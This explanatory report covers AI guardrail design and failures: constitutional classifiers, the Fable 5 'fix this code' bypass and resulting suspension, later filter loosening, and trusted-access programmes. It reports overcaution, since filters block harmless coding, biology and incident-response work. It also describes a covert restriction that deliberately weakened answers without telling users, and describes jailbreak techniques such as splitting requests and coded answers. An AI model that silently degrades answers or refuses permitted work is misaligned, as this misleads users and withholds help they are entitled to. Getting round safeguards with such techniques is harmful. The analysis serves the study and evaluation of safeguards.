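Even if jailbreaking times stayed flat, that would be something of an achievement, because if AISI's experts improve every year and still need six hours, the guardrails have improved too. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever developers have made progress, and he expects this to continue wherever there are determined attackers.

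None of the times shows how long one unchanged guardrail would last. AISI tested Models A and B once each. It tested GPT-5.6 repeatedly, but OpenAI changed the safeguards between rounds, so each round tested a different system. To measure decay, a team would have to keep a private copy of a model and its filters as they were at launch and attack it at intervals, say every three months. Each time, the team would first try every public attack to see how far known methods had eroded the protection, then search for a new one to see how much better attackers had become. The search would be hard to do well, because the original team would remember what worked last time and a new team might be more or less skilled.

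Such a test would probably find a sudden drop rather than a smooth decline, judging by Model A. Someone had to discover the attack that broke Model A, but the method was public by the time AISI tested it, and the jailbreak took 10 minutes. A guardrail that takes an expert seven hours to break at launch could lose nearly all of that protection on the day someone publishes the attack, and regain some of it when the developer blocks the method. The harm depends heavily on how many days pass between publication and the block.

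## Tightening the filters on Claude Fable 5 after a reported bypass

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. A US government order led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone within three days of its release. Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with a filter that blocks the reported technique but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The repair took less than three weeks, and people still disagree about whether the bypass was dangerous enough to require it.

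### How constitutional classifiers work

Fable 5's filters extend a design that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff begin by writing a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what a model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, the filter would block far too much ordinary chemistry.

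A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers covering both lists. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as known kinds of jailbreak, and another model generates new attacks. The team adds ordinary harmless conversations and trains the classifiers on all of this data. Because the examples are generated from the rules, staff can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating a new set, without waiting for real attacks.

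The 2025 design has two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A finished answer would be easier to judge, but users expect to see the text while the model is writing it.

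When a filter on Fable 5 blocks a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. This makes false positives less harmful, since a programmer with a harmless question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. A would-be attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given them anyway.

### Test results for the 2025 version and its successor

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to find one method that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In at least 3,000 hours (central estimate 4,720), they submitted 113 reports, and none succeeded. Nine got answers to more than six of the questions, often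 by exploiting the grading. For example, long, rambling answers scored well because they were more likely to contain the details that earned credit.

One apparent success came from a fault in the installation, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, but a real attacker would still have received those tokens.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it, and Anthropic acknowledged that it blocked too many harmless questions and used too much computing. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version on a smaller model, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.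 But the 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show how well the milder version would hold up. The increase in refusals was also measured on only 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. These attacks made the model less capable, with accuracy on a hard science test falling from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

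Their remedy was a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This took 50% more compute than the older design, so they looked for ways to reduce it. In the final version, a probe screens all traffic with a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

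| System | Running cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage screening with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A high-risk flaw here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The cost savings are large and fairly certain, but the security gain is less certain because the flaw rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the older design, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in seven. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the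 improvement must therefore have come from something other than the new design, perhaps different thresholds or a different mix of traffic.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed automated tools and much effort. This fits the AI Security Institute's record of eventually breaking every system it tested.

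### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to selected partners as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The partners belong to Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so Fable 5's safeguards had to stop the public from using this dangerous ability.

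Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch, and that it made the safety margin much wider than on any earlier model. External testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

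After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber filters should block. They should stop all requests for clearly criminal work, such as writing ransomware, as well as work that can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks, such as penetration testing. As a safety margin, the filters also block a large share of lower-risk requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow, including finding flaws that other tools can already find. Debugging and fixing known flaws should get through, though the filters sometimes block them by mistake.

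Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8. Nearly one in twenty could still have done so, which is high compared with the earlier filters' 0.05% refusal rate, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Fable 5 also sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, until Anthropic eased that restriction in August. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

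### A restriction that users couldn't see

Fable 5 notified users when it blocked a cyber or biology request, but it applied another restriction without notifying them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed this restriction in a single paragraph. When the model detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms of use.

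AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others' attempts to do the same. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible.

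The critics had a stronger case than one would think from the 0.03% figure. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was too hard for the model or the restriction weakened the answer. Everyone doing AI work therefore has reason to distrust the model's answers, even though the restriction never affects the great majority of these people. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so the developer doesn't get the complaints it needs to correct the filter.

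When a restriction is visible, users can reword a blocked request until it gets through. The AI Security Institute's testers had a similar advantage when they could see how OpenAI's classifiers had labelled each attempt. To withstand this, a developer also has to block close variants of a harmful request, many of which are harmless. A hidden restriction reveals less to users, so it can be narrower. The need to block harmless variants may partly explain why Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change, although its spokesperson attributed them to refining the classifiers against new threats.

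### Reported bypasses

Soon after Fable 5 launched, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed that he had used several AI agents together to get harmful cyber and chemistry content from the model. He also published what he said were its internal instructions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied his examples showed a real jailbreak of its core safeguards and had not confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

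Some security specialists nevertheless regarded the filters as broken. Schneier wrote that the restriction "was bypassed within days" (*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026). Pliny's claims, including any he has made since the model returned in July, are unverified. To verify them, someone independent would have to check that the answers were accurate and dangerous, and that they came from Fable 5 and not from Opus 4.8 after a fallback.

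0DIN, a company that pays researchers for AI jailbreaks, tried its catalogue of known techniques on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. The fall is encouraging, but the count doesn't measure how much harm each technique could do.

0DIN blames Pliny's post for the government's intervention, whereas Anthropic says the intervention followed a report by Amazon researchers. The fullest public description of the researchers' work comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws, quoted in Willison (2026). The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using both code with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then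 turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps.

Anthropic's account sounds more serious. It says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions could be accurate, because programmers check that a fix works by sending the program an input that used to trigger the flaw and confirming that nothing goes wrong, and the same input may be the start of an attack on a machine without the fix.

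After the model refused to help, the researchers got the same help by asking differently. That is a jailbreak on the usual definition, however harmless the result. Moussouris argues that it was not one, because defenders should be able to ask a model to find, fix and test flaws, and she has a good case that the filter should have allowed the work. Anthropic classes the technique as a minor jailbreak that reached into the safety margin. The exploit code is harder to fit into that description, since Anthropic's own list of things the filters should block includes writing exploits.

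### The order of 12 June

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the company's statement, which the software developer Willison reproduces, the letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, so it shut both off for everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, stopped working at 9:59 pm.

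Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government hasn't published the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that a US official confirmed the order exists, and describes it as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Anthropic said that the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details, and that officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally. The public's knowledge of the government's reasons therefore comes largely from Anthropic, the target of the order.

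Even so, there is a reasonable case for the order. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's analysis, summarises the concern that a jailbroken frontier model could give offensive cyber abilities to the wrong people. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Three days after launch, a simple change of wording had got past Fable 5's filters, and officials couldn't know how much further the technique might go. Anthropic had a commercial interest in concluding that it went no further. If it did go further, attackers could find flaws in the meantime, and nobody could take that knowledge back.

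Critics thought the order harmed the people it was supposed to protect. The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* reports on an open letter whose signatories urged the Trump administration to lift the restrictions and restore cybersecurity firms' access. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing quickly. Moussouris added that training models to refuse defensive work makes them worse at finding bugs.

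### The new filter and the return on 1 July

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon, and ran the same tests on other models. It says Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much weaker model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others had access to the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

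Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. It says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The 99% figure covers only that one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a different approach. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much their wording varied.

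Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which had issued the order. Anthropic reports that the researchers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were strong.

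The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false alarms against the benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the filters at launch. The Resilient Cyber analysis recounts how the filter sent its author's request for research on jailbreaks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

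On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set up a team that watches for jailbreak reports around the clock.

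Anthropic probably tightened the filter because it would have been hard to put the model back on sale with the same filter after the government had seen it fail, regardless of how much the failure helped attackers. The marginal harm of the blocked behaviour can't have been the reason, since by Anthropic's own account the technique unlocked nothing that other models couldn't do. The tighter filter provides reassurance, but ordinary programmers now bear part of the burden.

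### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

With no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, Anthropic and the government had no common terms for discussing whether this one was serious. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a cyber jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, including other AI models.
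- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Adding the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so the scores work like logarithms, and adding them multiplies the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that is twice as useful to an attacker and works on twice as many targets is roughly four times as dangerous. A technique with no capability gain adds no danger however widely it works, so scoring stops if capability gain is zero, and the level is CJS-0.

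Two invented examples illustrate this. In the first, a prompt posted on a public forum gets a model to point out outdated encryption settings on any website, which free scanners already do. In the second, a specialist team spends months developing a method that gets a model to write working exploits for flaws nobody else has found, then reports the method to the developer in confidence.

| Criterion | Public prompt for outdated settings | Confidential method for new exploits |
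|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, since free tools do the same | 4, the maximum, since it greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | High, works on any website | High, works on many kinds of flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | High, one prompt is enough | Low, needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Maximum, already public | 0, months of work and kept confidential |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably medium or high |

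The public prompt gets the lowest level despite high scores on everything except capability gain. The confidential method would become more serious if someone turned it into a program that a beginner could run. Reviewers can't lower a level, but they can raise it if they think the total understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique added no capability, which would make it CJS-0. The government might have disagreed, and the scale wouldn't have settled the argument, because the rating depends on which tools count as the baseline and how hard the testers push. A developer has an obvious interest in finding that other models can do the same. AI Frontiers reports that FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, has found that developers dispute the severity of its findings and decide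 for themselves when to fix the problems.

Resilient Cyber therefore wants an independent body to own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already developing a rating for AI vulnerabilities in general. It also warns against treating a severity score as a measure of risk. For years, American federal agencies decided which software flaws to fix first largely by their severity on a standard scale, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected machine. The government has since replaced that rule with one that considers such factors. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is likewise less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can control a company's servers, but Anthropic's four criteria don't distinguish between them.

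Anthropic still describes its scale as an early draft. The nearest thing to a later version is the Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating.

### Whether the bypass justified withdrawing the model

The case for a short suspension was that, for the first few days, it was unclear how much the technique could bypass. Once Anthropic had shown that much weaker models produced the same results, the published evidence no longer gave a good reason to keep Fable 5 offline. An attacker who wanted those results could have used Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 all along. The order also sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they intend to attack anyone, and it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had built it for.

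Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The researchers used code with known or planted flaws, which many models can find, so the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. It can't show what the same technique would do with harder code. A better test would ask Fable 5 to "fix" programs containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and compare its results with those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the suspension protected nobody, but if it did about as well as Mythos 5, the bypass would have been serious and the government's caution would look wise.

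Officials may also have had evidence they haven't released. Based on what is public, withdrawing both models for this long was out of proportion to a narrow bypass, particularly when a milder measure was available. Fable 5 could already pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request there during the testing and kept Fable 5 running for everything else.

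## Loosening filters that blocked too much

Five weeks after Fable 5 returned with a tighter cyber filter, Anthropic loosened the model's biology filter, which had been sending nearly every biology question to a weaker model. In September it loosened the cyber filter too. Both changes greatly reduced how many harmless requests the filters blocked, but Anthropic didn't publish the figures needed to tell whether harmful requests now get through more often.

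### The biology update of 7 August

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Useful and dangerous biology often involve the same work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A skilled attacker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

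Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months. It released the model with a crude filter instead, so that in the meantime people could use the model for everything the filter didn't block.

Staff then rewrote the classifier's constitution, its list of rules, to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked internal and external experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules. They also checked that it would still "generally" trigger on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes.

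In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology-related requests that fell back to another model dropped by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and classroom biology should now reach Fable 5, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, which by August had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Fable 5 therefore remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

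The size of the fall shows how imprecise the launch filter was. If the mix of requests stayed the same, the new filter lets through at least 85% of the requests that the launch filter blocked. Anthropic presumably considers nearly all of these newly allowed requests harmless.

Outsiders can't check how much the update reduced safety, because Anthropic doesn't give the rate of harmful requests missed before or after it. Suppose the launch filter blocked 100,000 biology requests over some period. The new filter would block 15,000 of them, and Fable 5 would answer the other 85,000. If one in 10,000 of those came from someone planning harm, the model would give eight or nine dangerous answers. Fallbacks would fall by 85% whether the number of dangerous answers was zero or a hundred. The word "generally" is too vague to help, since it could describe a classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests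 or one that catches 99.9%.

### Vulnerability finding in Fable 5.1

The cyber filter had also started out broad. In an internal test that The Hacker News (2026) reported at launch, the filter stopped the model from making any progress on offensive tasks, including searching for flaws.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cyber false positives fell by 60%, partly because these searches are now allowed. Fable 5.1 now does on request much of what the Amazon researchers had to coax out of Fable 5 in June.

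Requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. Anthropic doesn't explain the restriction on scanning compiled programs, but a likely reason is that people defending their own software usually have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

Anthropic published somewhat more about safety this time. Two outside organisations tested the cyber safeguards, Gray Swan ran automated attacks, and nobody found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These results are useful, but they don't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and they still don't include a miss rate for harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

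It is also unclear exactly what the headline figures measure. Anthropic describes the 60% both as a fall in false positives and as a fall in all interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. The two would be equal only if correct blocks fell by the same proportion or were too rare to affect the total. The August announcement applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, but the September one applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

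### Three ways to block less

A developer can make a filter block fewer harmless requests by building a better classifier, raising the threshold score at which the filter blocks a request, or narrowing the definition of what is forbidden. A better classifier distinguishes harmless from harmful requests more accurately, so it needn't miss more of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold does let more harmful requests through. A narrower definition lets through requests that the developer used to forbid and now allows.

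The table gives invented results for a test set of 100,000 harmless requests and 1,000 forbidden ones. Of the forbidden requests, 300 ask the model to find software flaws, and the narrower definition allows these.

| Change | Harmless requests blocked | Misses under the old rules | Misses under the rules now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 10,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
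| Better classifier | 4,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Higher threshold | 4,000 | 60 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
| Narrower definition | 4,000 | 314 of 1,000 | 14 of 700 |

The developer could truthfully announce 60% fewer false positives in all three cases. The risk added by the narrower definition depends on how much damage people could do with the 300 requests that the developer now allows. The filter's miss rate doesn't reflect that risk, because it is still 2% and covers only what the new rules forbid.

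The biology update was probably a mixture of a better classifier and a higher threshold. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at detecting subtle differences between harmless and dual-use requests. The company's diagram of the update shows requests on a line from harmless to harmful, with the filter's boundary moving towards the harmful end and shrinking the safety margin. A better classifier and a higher threshold would look the same on such a diagram. The definition of dangerous biology seems to have changed little, because the rewritten rules mostly spell out uses that Anthropic already regarded as harmless.

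Part of the change with Fable 5.1 was a narrower definition of what to block. This is hard to separate from an improvement in accuracy, because Anthropic had blocked some searches for vulnerabilities only as a safety margin. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% comes from allowing vulnerability finding and how much from a more accurate classifier. It could show this by running the old and new filters on the same labelled requests and publishing how often each filter wrongly blocks or wrongly allows a request, under both the old and new rules.

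### When blocking is worth its cost

Whether to block a request depends on how likely it is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, given everything the developer knows about it. Let *c* be the harm done by blocking a harmless request, and *L* the expected marginal harm of answering a harmful one.

Answering the request has an expected cost of *pL*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because blocking a harmful request costs nothing. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

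*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Adding *pc* to both sides gives *p*(*c* + *L*) > *c*, so the developer should block when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* = 1 and *L* = 1,000,000. The threshold is then 1/1,000,001, so the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. If other tools come to offer most of the same help, so that *L* falls to 100,000, the threshold rises to 1/100,001, or about one in 100,000.

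If the classifier estimates that a request has a one-in-300,000 chance of being harmful, answering it has an expected loss of about 3.3 with the larger *L*, compared with about 1 for blocking it, so the developer should block it. With the smaller *L*, the expected loss from answering the same request, with the same estimate, falls to about 0.33, so the developer should answer it.

This also shows why a very broad biology filter can be reasonable. If the worst outcome is bad enough, the developer should block even requests that are almost certainly harmless. Most blocks will then be false positives even if the classifier works perfectly, so a high false-positive rate isn't in itself evidence of a mistake.

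A better classifier estimates *p* more accurately for each request, so the developer can answer more requests without changing the threshold. The developer should change the threshold only when *c* or *L* changes. In biology, Anthropic still says that Fable 5 offers help that attackers can't get elsewhere, so *L* hasn't obviously fallen and the case for loosening depends on the classifier's accuracy. In cybersecurity, open-weight models catch up within months, which lowers *L* for tasks such as finding ordinary flaws.

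David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, put the cyber argument more bluntly in July, saying there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited a developer's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Sacks is right where the Chinese model does the task equally well, because *L* is then close to zero. But even when both models can find flaws, one may find far more dangerous ones, so the comparison has to cover the hardest version of the task that each can manage.

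Passing blocked requests to another model also affects the threshold, because it makes false positives less harmful. If this reduces *c* from 1 to 0.1, the threshold with the larger *L* falls to about one in ten million, which justifies blocking even more requests.

The rule is more useful for deciding which way to move a filter than for setting the exact threshold. Nobody knows *L* for a biological weapon to within a factor of ten, and a developer would have to label many millions of requests scored at one in a million to confirm that they are harmful that rarely. The rule also treats each request separately, although attackers can split a project across several requests. And *p* can rise after a filter loosens, because attackers then have a reason to disguise their requests as part of the newly allowed category. A threshold that was right on the day of the change may therefore be too loose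 six months later.

### Hugging Face's refused forensic requests

False positives usually do little harm, but in July 2026 guardrails hindered a company's investigation of an attack on its own systems. The company was Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

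The security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models through their developers' APIs, but the guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face doesn't name the models, but Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* both identify them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, the team was using Fable 5 about two weeks after it came back with the tighter filter, though it isn't known whether that filter blocked the requests.

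The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The team finished its analysis in hours and says this would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

The attacker faced no such obstacle. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged within days that its own models had carried out the break-in. According to Tech Trenches, the models were taking a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers and reduced the models' refusals.

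In the blocking rule, *c* was far above its usual value, because a delay could have given the intruder more time to use stolen credentials. *L* was probably low, since anyone could download GLM-5.2 and get the same analysis. Both favored answering, but the developers' filters had no information showing that the requests came from the victim or how urgent they were, and an attacker might have used the same logs to improve the next attack.

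Nobody has published how much time was lost to the refusals. Tech Trenches reports that the work with GLM-5.2 recovered about four times as many leaked secrets as the first automated scan. That doesn't measure the harm the guardrails did, because it compares GLM-5.2 with a simple scan rather than with what Claude would have found. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to find a substitute because it had its own processors and engineers whose job is running open-weight models. A hospital or a small software company would have had more trouble.

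Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident, though it says the episode isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The advice is sensible for a company, but it means the strictest hosted models lose some of their most responsible customers during incidents, when those customers need them most.

Overblocking can also lose developers business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. The developer bears that loss itself, whereas most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. It may therefore loosen a filter sooner than is good for the public, which is another reason to publish the miss rates.

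### Looser filters for people the developer has checked

Hugging Face complained that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Trusted access is meant to let the developer know who is asking. The developer can then assign a much lower *p* to the same request when it comes from a known incident responder, and answer it without loosening the filter for everyone.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals whose work the standard filter blocks access to Claude models, including the Mythos models, with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the Mythos access with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in late August that the first participants had enrolled. In September, only a set of American organisations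 could use Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers can now apply for advanced access, and vetted organisations can use the newest Mythos model.

Anthropic has published more detailed entry conditions for its parallel programme in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | What it opens | Limit on users |
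|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None by default |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

Hugging Face's investigation would fall under Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in two days. Even that quick a review is slow for a company under attack, so a security team needs to apply beforehand.

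OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, after rating it its first model with critical hacking ability. At launch, it gave a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that these were people and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It conceded that Astra's safeguards would at first hinder defenders more than it ultimately intended, and said that wider access would follow through its Daybreak Blue programme.

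That access was narrower than its name suggests. Individuals and organisations can both apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing, is open only to approved businesses. According to OpenAI, by late November Astra refused fewer requests from Blue users only if their organisation also had Red approval, so an independent researcher with Blue approval got the same safeguards as users with no approval. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, refused fewer requests only for users with Red approval.

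Defenders without Red approval could still use less restricted versions of older or smaller models. OpenAI had widened the programme in August. At the time, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also tightens its filters for accounts it considers high-risk, so Astra refuses a broader range of their cyber requests.

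### Stolen and false identities

The safety of a looser filter for approved users depends on how well the developer knows who is using each account. Suppose impostors control one in 1,000 approved accounts, all their requests are harmful, and every account sends the same number of requests. Then *p* is at least 0.1%, even if all the other users are honest. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 100,000, this is above the threshold of about 0.001%, so the developer should keep blocking.

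Trusted access can still make sense because blocking a professional does more harm than blocking a casual user. If *c* is 1,000 for a security team during a breach, the threshold rises to 1,000/101,000, or about 1%, and the developer should answer. With *L* at 1,000,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the decision could go either way. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that programmes for the most dangerous abilities need far better identity checks than programmes for routine defence.

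Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires individuals to show a physical government photo ID, and may require a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. Organisations must also give a legal name, address and business registration number. These checks should stop the crudest false identities, such as the thousands of fake accounts that Anthropic says people use for distillation. They would do less against a front company with a patient backer. A small testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and one recent client reference or redacted report. A government could arrange all of this for a front company, although Anthropic doesn't promise to approve every firm that meets the conditions.

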